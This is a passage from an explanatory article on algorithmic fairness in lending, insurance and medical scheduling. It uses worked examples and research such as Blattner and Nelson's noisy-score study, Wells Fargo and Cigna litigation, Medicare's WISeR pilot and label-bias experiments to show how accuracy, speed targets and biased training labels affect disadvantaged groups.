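| Group B | 30 | 27 (90%) | 70 | 49 (70%) |

In group A, most people with short credit files would not repay a loan, but in group B, which might consist of recent immigrants, most would. The bank's model does not use group membership, so it treats all 170 applicants with short files alike. Only 79 of them (46%) would repay, so the most accurate rule is to reject all 170.

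| Rule | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | A's good borrowers rejected | B's good borrowers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all short files | 87.8% | 92.2% | 48.0% | 30 of 790 (3.8%) | 49 of 76 (64.5%) |
| Approve everyone | 86.6% | 87.8% | 76.0% | None | None |

Rejecting applicants with short files gets 40 more decisions right in group A and 28 fewer in group B. The net gain is 12 correct decisions, so a bank that maximises accuracy will choose this rule, even though it rejects almost two-thirds of the good borrowers in group B.

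Group B loses out because it is small. If it were as large as group A, with each group's repayment rates unchanged, 65% of all applicants with short files would repay. Approving everyone would be 82% accurate, while rejecting applicants with short files would be only 70% accurate. Size matters only because applicants with short files repay at different rates in the two groups. If 30% of group B's short-file applicants would repay, as in group A, rejecting them would be the more accurate rule for group B too.

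Maximising profit would not help group B in this case. The bank has no information that separates the 49 good borrowers with short files in group B from the 21 bad ones, so it can only treat each of them as having a 70% chance of repaying. With a break-even point of 80%, it would expect to lose money on these applicants and would reject them even if it considered group B separately. Calculating the AUC for each group would at least reveal the problem, since file length has an AUC of 0.80 in group A and 0.62 in group B.

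### Noisier scores for people with thin files

Blattner and Nelson found a similar weakness in real credit scores. They obtained anonymised credit records for 50 million American consumers from TransUnion, a large credit bureau, and linked them to data on property, lenders and household characteristics. They examined people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016, inferring race and ethnicity from names and addresses. Rejected applicants had no new mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on another kind of loan within two years.

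In one study, the credit score VantageScore 3.0 had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The gap by income was wider, with an AUC of 0.787 for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes and 0.868 for the rest.

Thin credit files were part of the reason. The AUC was 0.72 among people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 among those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less reliable for people with a serious past default, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have one. Differences in the length, variety and default history of files together accounted for 46% of the gap in AUC by minority status and 53% of the gap by income.

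An unreliable score can hurt good borrowers because it gives the lender less reason to treat them as unusual. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender combines what the score indicates about an applicant with the average for applicants of that kind. With the score as the only evidence, this gives

estimate = *w* × (score's indication) + (1 − *w*) × (average)

*w* = *h* / (*h* + *h*₀)

Here *h* is the precision of the score (1 divided by the variance of its noise), and *h*₀ is 1 divided by the variance of true risk among the applicants. The weight *w* is close to 1 for a precise score and close to 0 for a noisy one.

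This example uses percentages in place of the model's technical risk scale. The average applicant in a group has a 70% chance of repaying, the lender's threshold is 80%, and one applicant's record points to 95%. If *w* is 0.9, the lender's estimate is 92.5% and the applicant gets the loan. If *w* is 0.3, the estimate is 77.5% and the lender refuses. Noise can also help a risky applicant from a safer group. If the group average is 90% and the applicant's record points to 60%, the estimate is 63% with the precise score (*w* = 0.9) and 81% with the noisy one (*w* = 0.3), which is just enough for approval.

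To estimate the effect on mortgage decisions, Blattner and Nelson fitted their model to data on approvals, scores and defaults. They estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. Lenders did not seem to apply a stricter standard to minorities, because the marginal minority borrower defaulted slightly more often (6.9% of the time) than the marginal non-minority borrower (6.3%). Yet the rate of inefficient rejections, which a lender would not have made if it had known the applicant's true probability of default, was 9.7% for minority applicants and 3.2% for others.

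The researchers then simulated what would happen if scores were as precise for minority applicants as for others. The minority approval rate rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, closing about half the gap with the non-minority rate of 54.5%. Inefficient rejections of minority applicants fell from 9.7% to 6.0%. The simulation kept existing differences in underlying default risk, including any that result from discrimination at work or elsewhere. It also assumed a perfectly competitive market, so these figures are only rough estimates.

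### Is group size the problem?

If minority applicants' scores were unreliable because these applicants were outnumbered in the training data, as group B was in the short-file example, lenders could make the scores more reliable by giving these applicants more weight in training or building a separate model for them. Blattner and Nelson tried both. They trained models on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants, 23% of them from minorities, using up to 219 items from each person's credit report. The table gives the AUCs for XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees.

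| Training method | Non-minority AUC | Minority AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One model, with equal weight for each group | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Neither change made much difference. The AUC alone is not enough to show this, because it depends only on how the model ranks applicants, and extra weight for a group can change the model's estimates without changing anyone's rank. In the short-file example, giving group B as much weight as group A raises the estimate for a short file from 46% to 65%, but long files still rank above short ones. However, the XGBoost model's average squared error, which depends on the estimates themselves, also did not change for either group when Blattner and Nelson changed the weights.

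This is probably because the same entries in a credit report predicted default in much the same way for real minority and non-minority mortgage applicants. In the invented example, a short file was a bad sign in one group and a fairly good one in the other. Other lenders' customers could be more like that example, so a bank would have to check its own data.

The type of file did not explain the whole gap either. The rest was concentrated among people with no past default on record. One possible reason is that disadvantaged borrowers more often use payday lenders, which don't report to the main credit bureaus. Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records from another bureau, but the gap did not narrow. Another possibility is that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict from any record. The researchers found some evidence for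 this but could not confirm it.

### Who gains from a more accurate model

Lenders are replacing simple scoring formulas with machine learning partly because it predicts default better. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examined who would benefit from this change in the American mortgage market. The researchers took nine million mortgages approved between 2009 and 2013, followed them for three years, and predicted default with both a conventional statistical model and a machine-learning model.

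The machine-learning model was more accurate, but it benefited some groups more than others. Ramadorai's *Objective unfairness* (2019), a summary by one of the researchers, classes borrowers as "winners" if they looked safer under the new model than under the old one. About 65% of white and Asian borrowers were winners, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

Race was not an input, but the model might have inferred it from other inputs, which the researchers call triangulation. To check, they added race to the model, and the comparison with the old model hardly changed. If the model had gained most of its accuracy by inferring race, the change should have been larger. They concluded that triangulation played some part but that the main cause was flexibility, the ability to find more complicated relationships between permitted inputs and default.

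Suppose a simple model lowers estimated risk by the same amount for each extra £1,000 of income. A more flexible model might show that risk rises steeply below an income of £20,000. If people in group B are more likely to earn less than that, the flexible model is more likely to raise their estimated risk, even though it has no data on group membership. Removing proxy features would not prevent this unless the lender also removed income, which is relevant to whether someone can repay.

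Applicants rated as riskier can still get loans. The researchers also simulated how lenders would use the predictions. In a column for VoxEU, a website where economists write about their research, they report that the uneven effects showed up strongly in the interest rates offered to successful applicants, but that machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups in decisions about whether to lend at all. The same model could therefore approve more Black and Hispanic applicants while widening the differences in the interest rates borrowers pay.

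At another lender, better prediction came with a wider gap in approvals. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The 12-month default rate was 15.2%, so approving everyone would have been right about 85% of the time. A logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted inputs, had an AUC of 0.734, and a neural network had an AUC of 0.792.

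Alcarva compared approvals using the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group. For an ethnically and economically marginalised group, the ratio was 0.67 under the logistic regression and 0.58 under the neural network. For example, if the lender approved 60% of the comparison group with either model, it would approve about 40% of the marginalised group with the simpler logistic regression and about 35% with the more accurate neural network. Neither model used sensitive characteristics as inputs.

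A low ratio does not prove discrimination, as France's financial supervisor, ACPR, notes in a discussion paper on algorithmic fairness (ACPR, 2026). The paper treats discrimination as a judgement that depends on norms and context. The neural network might have rejected more people in the marginalised group because it correctly identified more defaulters there. The simpler model's errors are harder to justify, since among applicants who would repay, its approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the marginalised group. Alcarva also narrowed the disparities with only a small loss of AUC, so better prediction did not require the wider gap.

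### When better prediction opens up credit

Crude rules can also exclude people, and better information can bring them back in. Suppose the bank in the short-file example starts looking at bank statements and finds that 50 of the 170 applicants with short files have money left over every month. Ten of these are in group A, of whom 9 would repay, and 40 are in group B, of whom 38 would repay. If the bank approves these 50 along with everyone who has a long file, its accuracy rises from 87.8% to 92.2%, and it rejects 14.5% of group B's good borrowers instead of 64.5%. The new loans are also profitable, because 94% of these borrowers would repay.

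Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, found similar but smaller gains in American data. They did the study for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, with funding from JP Morgan Chase and Capital One. They combined credit bureau records with cash-flow data from people's bank accounts to predict repayment on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The approval rates in the table assume that a lender accepts applicants up to a 3% risk cut-off, which is typical of mainstream lenders.

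| Model | Data | AUC | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Credit bureau | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression | Credit bureau and cash flow | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Machine learning | Credit bureau | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Machine learning | Credit bureau and cash flow | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Machine learning using only credit bureau data increased approvals by nearly 4% and lowered the approval rate among eventual defaulters by at least 9%. Zhao and Cochran calculate that a 4% rise in approvals at similar cut-offs would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 152,000 more mortgages a year in the United States. Predictions improved for every credit-history, income, and racial or ethnic group they examined. People with recent negative entries on their credit records had particularly large and consistent gains in approvals.

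These gains depended on the risk cut-off. At the higher cut-offs that subprime lenders might use, machine learning increased approvals by less, or reduced them, while making even larger percentage cuts in loans to people who later defaulted.

This pattern makes sense because better prediction spreads people's estimates further apart. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and a crude model gives 100 people the same 70% chance. The lender rejects them all. If a better model gives half of them a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, the lender approves 50. But if the crude model gives all 100 people an 85% chance, the lender approves them all. With a better model that splits them evenly between 95% and 75%, it rejects 50. More accurate prediction therefore tends to increase approvals in groups that a lender mostly rejects, provided those groups include good borrowers, and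 to reduce approvals in groups that it mostly approves.

When Blattner and Nelson simulated equally precise scores for low-income and higher-income applicants, the low-income approval rate rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%. Low-income applicants' scores had been only moderately noisier to begin with, so there was less to correct. Inefficient approvals fell from 9.9% to 5.5%, but inefficient rejections rose from 6.2% to 8.6%. The lender made fewer mistakes overall, but some good borrowers did worse.

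A more sophisticated model trained on the same data can improve accuracy for every group without closing the gap between them. In Blattner and Nelson's tests, moving from logistic regression to XGBoost raised the AUC from 0.786 to 0.840 for minority applicants and from 0.835 to 0.887 for others. XGBoost ranked minority applicants slightly better than logistic regression had ranked non-minority applicants, but the AUC gap between the groups narrowed by only 0.002.

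New information has more potential to narrow the gap, particularly if it covers people the lender knows little about. American mortgage lenders already use information beyond the credit score, such as an applicant's debts relative to income. When Blattner and Nelson removed this information from their simulation, the rate of inefficient rejections rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants, but only from 3.2% to 3.9% for others. More data does not always help, however, as the payday loan records did nothing to narrow the gap.

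Zhao and Cochran found that adding cash-flow data to credit data or a credit score raised the AUC by only about 0.3% to 0.7%. However, their sample was skewed towards people with good scores and higher incomes, and it contained few people with little or no credit history. Cash-flow data might help those people most, since someone with no loans can still have years of bank statements. Zhao and Cochran expect larger benefits in a more representative sample but could not test this.

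The evidence is better for small businesses. In a separate study of more than 38,000 loans from two online lenders, FinRegLab (2025) found that cash-flow data improved predictions most for young firms and firms short of money. These firms often struggle to get credit because lenders consider them too risky.

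## Speed as the objective

Extra information about an applicant helps only if the lender takes the time to check it. A lender that also wants quick decisions might measure its staff or software by the average time to a decision, the share of applications decided within two days, or the number of files each employee closes in a month.

All of these measures count a wrong rejection the same as a correct approval, and the rejection is often quicker. If a bank cannot confirm an applicant's income automatically, it can spend an hour on phone calls and documents or reject the application in a second, so a target for speed alone favours rejection.

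### What happens when time runs out

A bank that is short of time is likely to drop slow checks that seldom change a decision. Suppose that a 15-minute call to an applicant's employer changes the decision for 2% of people in group A and 20% of people in group B, and that group A makes up four-fifths of applicants. Across all applicants, the call changes 5.6% of decisions. The bank may see that as a poor use of time, even though the call would change the decision for one in five people in group B.

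The bank will then rely more on automatic checks, which compare the application with payroll records, credit files and identity databases. These work well for someone with one salaried job, a settled address and a long credit record. They are more likely to fail for someone who has several employers, is paid in cash, recently moved to the country, has little credit history, or has a name spelled differently on two documents. Such people may still be able to repay a loan.

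Suppose 800 people in group A and 200 in group B apply, and automatic verification fails for 80 people in each group. Staff have time to review only 40 of these 160 files, and they take 20 from each group. When the deadline passes, the bank declines the other 120 people, 60 from each group. The bank has then rejected 7.5% of group A and 30% of group B for lack of time.

The general rule is

share rejected for lack of time = share who fail verification × share of failed files left unreviewed

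The share is 7.5% for group A (10% × 75%) and 30% for group B (40% × 75%). If staff had time for 80 files instead of 40, the shares would fall to 5% and 20%, but group B's would still be four times as high.

This can happen even if the groups are equally creditworthy. If 90% of applicants in each group would repay, whether or not they pass verification, the bank turns away 54 of the 720 good borrowers in group A and 54 of the 180 in group B. An audit of its credit model would find nothing wrong, because the bank rejected these people without using their scores.

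The order in which staff review files also matters. Suppose a file from group A takes half an hour to review and one from group B takes an hour, because its documents are less familiar. Reviewing 20 of each takes 30 hours. The table shows other ways staff could use the same 30 hours.

| Order of review | Files reviewed | Group A declined without review | Group B declined without review |
|---|---|---|---|
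| Equal numbers from each group | 40 | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Quickest files first | 60 | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Slowest files first | 30 | 80 of 800 (10%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

If the bank rewards staff for the number of files they close, staff will do best by taking the quickest files first, which is the worst order for group B. Taking the slowest first halves the number closed and still leaves group B with the higher rejection rate.

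The bank must also decide what to do with applications still open at the deadline. Declining them all amounts to a knockout rule, a fixed condition that rejects people before any individual assessment. It can also lose the bank money. Using the earlier figures of a £1,000 gain on a good loan and a £4,000 loss on a default, an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying brings an expected profit of £500, so declining 120 such applicants loses the bank an expected £60,000. But some unverified applications may be fraudulent. If fewer than 80% of these applicants would repay, the bank would be right to decline them unless it could review them first.

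Approving open files by default moves the risk to the organisation. This happened at an insurance company Kerr described, where employees learned to pay doubtful claims to meet a two-day payment target.

A third possibility is to leave the files open. Some applicants will then give up or go to another lender. The bank may record them as withdrawn, so a comparison of rejection rates would miss them.

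### Overbooked clinics

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examines a time-based objective in medical scheduling. It studies clinics that use machine learning to predict which patients will miss their appointments. These clinics book two patients into some slots so that the doctor has someone to see if one doesn't arrive.

The scheduling software minimises a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime and idle time. The schedule with the lowest sum usually puts the patients most likely to miss their appointments into the overbooked slots, where those who do come tend to wait longer.

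Suppose two patients are booked into the same slot, and each has a 50% chance of coming. A patient who comes has a 50% chance of finding the other one there, and then a 50% chance of being second in line, so their chance of waiting for a whole appointment is 25%. A patient with their own slot has no such wait. If the two patients each had a 90% chance of coming, the chance of that wait would be 45%, so the clinic keeps total waiting down by double-booking the patients who are less likely to come.

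If people in one racial group are more likely to miss appointments, perhaps because they find it harder to get time off work, the software will put more of them in overbooked slots. Those who arrive on time then wait longer because the software wrongly predicted that they would miss their appointments. INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), an announcement from the journal's publisher, reports that Black patients can wait 30% longer than others.

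Samorani and colleagues added the racial gap in waiting times to the objective, so that the software minimised the gap along with the clinic's costs. In tests on simulated and real data, this eliminated the gap with no significant increase in scheduling cost. Fairer schedules must therefore have been available at about the same cost, but the original objective did not favour them.

A bank with too few reviewers may not be able to solve its problem as easily, because reviewing another 120 loan files takes extra staff time, while rearranging appointments does not.

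### The Wells Fargo litigation

In 2020, American interest rates fell and homeowners rushed to refinance, or replace their mortgages with cheaper ones. Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks, approved 47% of refinancing applications from Black homeowners and 72% of those from white homeowners. Other lenders together approved 71% of applications from Black homeowners. These figures come from a Bloomberg analysis summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Braxton v. Wells Fargo Bank*. The bank did not dispute them but attributed the gap to "legitimate, credit-related factors", according to Claims Journal's *Wells Fargo Racial Disparity Case Heads to Class Action Decision*.

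In January 2023, a judge combined six lawsuits by borrowers against Wells Fargo into one. In the *Amended and Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2023), eight Black and Latino applicants allege that the bank did not replace loan staff who left and relied on an automated underwriting system called CORE with little or no human supervision. They say the number of applications each loan processor was expected to handle rose from 30 a month to more than 50, and sometimes nearly 100, and that processors could not override CORE. For someone who works 160 hours a month, the time available per application would fall from more than five hours to about three, and at times to little more than an hour and a half.

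The plaintiffs also allege that Wells Fargo delayed non-white applicants until many withdrew. Customers said loan officers had told them that the bank's tools treated some areas with large Black populations as ineligible for "rapid valuations". Aaron Braxton, a Los Angeles homeowner who says he had always paid his mortgage on time, waited more than nine months to refinance it. He says the bank approved his application the day after he contacted the federal housing department.

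If these allegations are true, the case closely resembles the example of the overloaded reviewers, but later evidence supports a different account of how the bank made decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification* (2025) describes CORE as a workflow tool that guides applications through the bank and makes no lending decisions. A separate program, the Risk Engine, assigned applicants to credit risk classes. Its largest component contained 14,000 rules, while another, the Enhanced Credit Score, was a scorecard simple enough to calculate by hand. The plaintiffs accepted that human underwriters made the final decision.

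By this stage, the plaintiffs had also changed whom they wanted to represent. The complaint proposed a class of minority applicants whose applications took longer than average, but the later request left this out. It focused mainly on people Wells Fargo had rejected even though they passed an automated credit check, run by the bank or an outside agency. The court therefore did not decide whether minority applicants waited longer or whether heavy workloads led to rejections. The new focus also fits poorly with the claim that staff could not override the computer, since the bank rejected these applicants after they had passed the automated check.

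The plaintiffs' expert found that differences in the main underwriting factors did not explain the racial gap in approvals. The bank's expert largely accepted her statistics but argued that nobody could know why the bank had rejected people unless they examined individual files. On 5 August 2025, Judge James Donato refused to let the case proceed as a class action, which could have covered at least 119,100 people. He ruled that the plaintiffs had no class-wide evidence that the system they challenged had caused the gap.

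The judge did not find that Wells Fargo had treated applicants fairly, and left the plaintiffs free to pursue their claims individually. The bank's request for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, was still pending. In August 2026, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation* still listed the case as ongoing.

A separate lawsuit ended in May 2026, when another judge approved a settlement between Wells Fargo and shareholders who had accused its executives and directors of failing to guard against discriminatory lending and hiring. American Banker's *Wells Fargo settles lawsuit alleging hiring, lending discrimination* reports that the bank must create a $100 million fund to help low- and moderate-income home buyers and borrowers. The bank denied any wrongdoing, and the settlement does not establish whether the accusations were true.

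### Fast refusals in health insurance

Cigna, an American health insurer, uses a program called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether the treatment on a claim matches the patient's diagnosis. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), Cigna used it to refuse around 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. Its doctors reportedly spent little more than a second on each. At that speed, 300,000 reviews would take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

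Patients sued Cigna in 2023, arguing that it had broken a California law that requires "thorough, fair, and objective" reviews. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the lawsuit baseless and said that only a small subset of services went through PxDx.

In March 2025, a judge allowed part of the case to proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that Cigna's rules required a human doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. But the judge found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, Cigna and the two remaining named plaintiffs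 were still gathering evidence. They proposed that the plaintiffs apply for class-action status by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027.

The case is about wrongful denial in general. Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al* lists claims such as unjust enrichment and unfair competition, but no claim that Cigna treated one group of patients worse than another. A rule that rejects unusual combinations of treatment and diagnosis could affect some groups more than others, but showing this would require denial rates for each group.

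In January 2026, the US government began a larger experiment, a pilot called WISeR in Medicare, its health insurance programme mainly for older people. Medicare has traditionally required advance permission for few treatments. Under the pilot, doctors in six states must request approval for more than a dozen services if they want to be sure that Medicare will pay. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI, and a human clinician must review every denial.

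The companies are supposed to respond within 72 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the companies' performance. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) cites a letter in which the agency that runs Medicare told one company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter.

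Many patients therefore experienced the third outcome, a request left open. At one hospital system in Washington State, urgent approvals took 1 day before WISeR and 15 to 20 days under it, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell. Innovaccer, another company with the same launch date, planned to approve every request automatically because its software would not be fully working in time, so approval by default was evidently possible.

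Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. The deadline may have had little to do with this, because the companies also had a financial reason to deny requests. Each earns a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, although it loses that payment if the patient wins an appeal. According to the records EFF obtained, poor quality scores, which cover timeliness and accuracy, reduce the companies' payments by only 5–10%.

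Private Medicare plans overturned 75% of denials on appeal, according to a 2018 government report cited in a letter from the Office of Representative DelBene (2026). This is some evidence that a second look often changes the result, but patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the figure cannot show how many denials were wrong overall. Appealing also takes time and persistence, which a patient in pain may not have.

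Nobody has yet shown that WISeR treats some groups of patients worse than others. Cohen warns that AI-driven reviews can lead to discriminatory denials, but the figures she reports cover all patients together. Hanson points out that the agency's letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care either. In July 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to end WISeR, and the programme was still running in November.

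### When automation opens up lending

Automation has also been associated with more lending to a disadvantaged group. During the pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) offered loans to small businesses through private lenders. The government set the terms and bore the credit risk, but the lenders chose which firms to serve. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got their PPP loans primarily from automated "fintech" lenders, which operate mainly online.

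When traditional banks automated their loan processing, their PPP lending to Black-owned firms also increased. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because Black business owners preferred online lenders or had no existing relationship with a bank. Howell and colleagues report that differences in how firms applied, their existing banking relationships, their performance and their fraud rates could not fully explain the results. Fraud matters here because a fast lender might approve fraudulent applications that a careful one would catch.

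According to the researchers, automation helped by making smaller loans worthwhile, letting banks serve more places, and removing human bias from decisions.

The first is cost. Suppose a lender earns a 5% fee, or $500 on a $10,000 loan. If processing the application by hand costs $800, the lender loses money and will prefer larger firms. If software cuts the cost to $50, the small loan becomes profitable. Firms that need small loans benefit, and Black-owned firms benefit more if they are more likely to be small.

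The evidence for the third explanation is that Black-owned firms relied on fintech lenders especially in areas with high racial animus. Lower costs alone would not explain this, since software is no cheaper in those areas. The pattern makes more sense if some bank staff treated Black applicants worse and automated lenders gave their own staff less opportunity to do so.

These findings apply less directly to ordinary lending. PPP lenders did not have to predict who would repay, so the study cannot show whether an automated credit score would be fair. A bank that lends its own money also has more reason to refuse an application it cannot verify.

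Even so, the study shows that faster processing need not harm people whom banks have served badly. The effect depends partly on how the time is saved. Removing human discretion can prevent a prejudiced employee from rejecting someone, but it can also mean that nobody phones an employer or recognises a foreign payslip. Applicants may be better off without an employee's involvement if the software can handle their applications, but otherwise they need someone to review the file.

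Average processing time does not distinguish between these situations. In the earlier example, suppose the bank decides its 840 verified applications in one day each and takes 21 days to review each of the other 160. The average is 4.2 days. If software that reads payslips and bank statements cuts each review to 6 days, the average falls to 1.8 days. The bank could reach the same average without the software by reviewing 40 of the 160 files in 21 days each and declining the other 120 on the first day. In that case, 30% of group B would be rejected without a review.

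## Training on past lending decisions

A lender that replaces a prejudiced loan officer with a model trained on that officer's past decisions is likely to get the same rejections. The training label is whether the officer approved each application, so a model that predicts it well copies the officer's decisions, including the prejudiced ones.

Past treatment can also affect labels that record real events, such as default. Earlier exclusion, higher prices or lower wealth may have helped to cause the outcome. For example, if lenders charged someone more because of their race, that person had larger instalments to pay. A model that rates this person as risky may be right, and a bank could lose money by ignoring the rating.

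### Copying a loan officer's rule

Suppose a bank's loan officers used to approve people in group A who earned at least £30,000 and people in group B who earned at least £40,000. The bank takes 1,000 of their decisions, deletes the group field but keeps income and postcode, and trains a model on them with "approved" or "rejected" as the label. Nine in ten people in group A live in the north of the city, and nine in ten in group B live in the south.

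In each group of 500 applicants, 100 earn less than £30,000, 200 earn between £30,000 and £40,000, and 200 earn more. The officers treated the groups differently only in the middle band.

| Middle-income applicants | Group A | Group B | Approved by the officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 180 | 20 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| South | 20 | 180 | 20 of 200 (10%) |

The model has no data on anyone's group, but in its training data middle-income people in the north usually got a loan and those in the south usually didn't. If it approves everyone with a predicted chance of approval above 50%, it will require an income of £30,000 in the north and £40,000 in the south. This is the officers' rule with postcode in place of group. The officers approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and the model approves 76% and 44%. It rejects 20 middle-income people in group A whom the officers would have approved,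 because they live in the south.

The model agrees with the officers on 960 of the 1,000 applications, so its accuracy is 96%. Its accuracy on held-back applications would be similar, because the same officers decided those too. If the bank also deleted postcode, no rule based on income could match more than 80% of the officers' decisions. A developer who compared the two models by accuracy would put postcode back.

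Repayment would be a better label. If 90% of middle-income people in both groups would repay, the model rejects 162 good borrowers among the 180 people in group B it turns down in the south. But the officers never lent to middle-income people in group B, so the bank has no repayment records for them.

### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

Real applications contain many more clues than a postcode. In their admissions experiment, Isley and colleagues replaced names, pronouns, titles and other obvious signs of gender with neutral terms. The AUC for predicting gender from the text embeddings fell only from 0.996 to 0.813, because the writing still contained subtler patterns that differed between men and women.

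The AUC was only 0.617 with the 396 admissions criteria that replaced the embeddings. This difference had a large effect on who got into a simulated programme that admitted the top fifth of applicants. When the researchers raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of 2.5 points each, the embedding model admitted almost no women.

This experiment also shows how a held-out test can favour the wrong model. The researchers had both the biased and the original scores, and found that the embedding model predicted the biased scores more accurately than the criteria model did, but was worse at predicting the original scores. An admissions office with only the biased scores would have chosen the embedding model.

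The criteria did not protect against every kind of bias. In another test, the researchers gave extra points to people who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. Changing an applicant's apparent gender did not affect the criteria model's predictions, but the quality of the admitted class still fell as the extra points increased. The model had a legitimate input for degree subject and learned to give it too much weight.

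*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tests how much the strength of proxy features matters, using seven datasets, one of them on credit risk. The researchers changed a share of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels, such as "good credit", to unfavourable ones in the training data, but left the test data unchanged. They repeated each experiment ten times and compared how often the models wrongly gave people in each group the unfavourable prediction, which in lending is the false-rejection rate.

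The table gives the difference in this rate between the disadvantaged and advantaged groups, in percentage points. Proxy strength is the AUC for predicting a person's group from the other inputs.

| Prediction and groups | Proxy strength | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, by sex | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| High income, by sex | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
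| Good credit, by age | 0.794 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| No reoffending, by ethnicity | 0.694 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Changing a fifth of the labels was enough to produce a clear effect in the first two cases, where the other inputs revealed sex almost perfectly. In the last two, the proxies were weak, and even changing every favourable label in the disadvantaged group had no statistically significant effect on the gap. The credit results varied a lot between repetitions, and only the rise to 25 points was significant.

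False labels can do harm even when the gap between groups is small. A model can learn to give unfavourable predictions mainly to the disadvantaged group if the data contains strong proxies for group membership. When the proxies are weak, the model cannot tell the groups apart well, so it also gives more unfavourable predictions to the advantaged group, as happened in the credit, reoffending and employment data.

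When the researchers removed the inputs most closely related to the protected characteristic, one at a time, the false labels had less effect on the gap. Removing proxy features can therefore help, but a lender may have to remove many inputs, including some that are relevant to repayment.

Adding more past cases may not help either, because more files from the same biased officers would give a model more evidence of the rule those officers applied. Leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data significantly widened the gap in only two of eight comparisons. When 20% of the group's favourable labels were false, leaving the group out produced a smaller average gap in six of the eight, although most of these differences were small compared with the variation between repetitions.

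The researchers chose at random which labels to change. Real loan officers are more likely to disagree about borderline applicants, so these figures are not estimates of the effect at a bank. The original labels may also be biased.

### When past treatment helps to cause default

Two people each borrow £5,000 over five years, and each has £150 left every month after living costs. One pays 10% interest, or about £106 a month in instalments. The other belongs to a group that lenders have long charged more, and pays 20%, or about £132 a month. If both lose £30 of monthly income, only the first can still pay.

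The bank correctly records one repayment and one default. A model trained on many cases like these will rate people in the second group as riskier, using any inputs that indicate which group they belong to. If the bank responds by charging them more, it will cause more of the defaults that the model predicts. A test on held-out loans would not reveal this effect of pricing, because those borrowers also paid unequal prices.

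In this example, whether a rejection is false depends on the interest rate. The second borrower would repay at 10% but default at 20%, so a bank that lends only at 20% is right to refuse them. Including the interest rate in the training data can help separate its effect from that of the borrower's other circumstances, provided that similar people have paid different rates. If the bank leaves the rate out, the model may attribute defaults caused by higher rates to a postcode where people tended to pay more.

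Low savings are harder to correct for. If earlier lenders refused to give someone's parents a mortgage, the family may have less money to fall back on when a car breaks down. A missed payment is then a real sign of risk, even though the borrower did nothing to cause it. A more accurate model or a cleaner label would not change this.

Research on American mortgages suggests that differences in applicants' finances account for more of the racial gap in rejections than biased decisions do. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, minority applicants have significantly lower credit scores and higher leverage than white applicants. Automated underwriting systems that do not use race are also less likely to approve them. Risk factors in the data explain most of the gap in lenders' denials, leaving 1–2 percentage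 points, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least some of the rest. These results do not show why credit scores and leverage differ.

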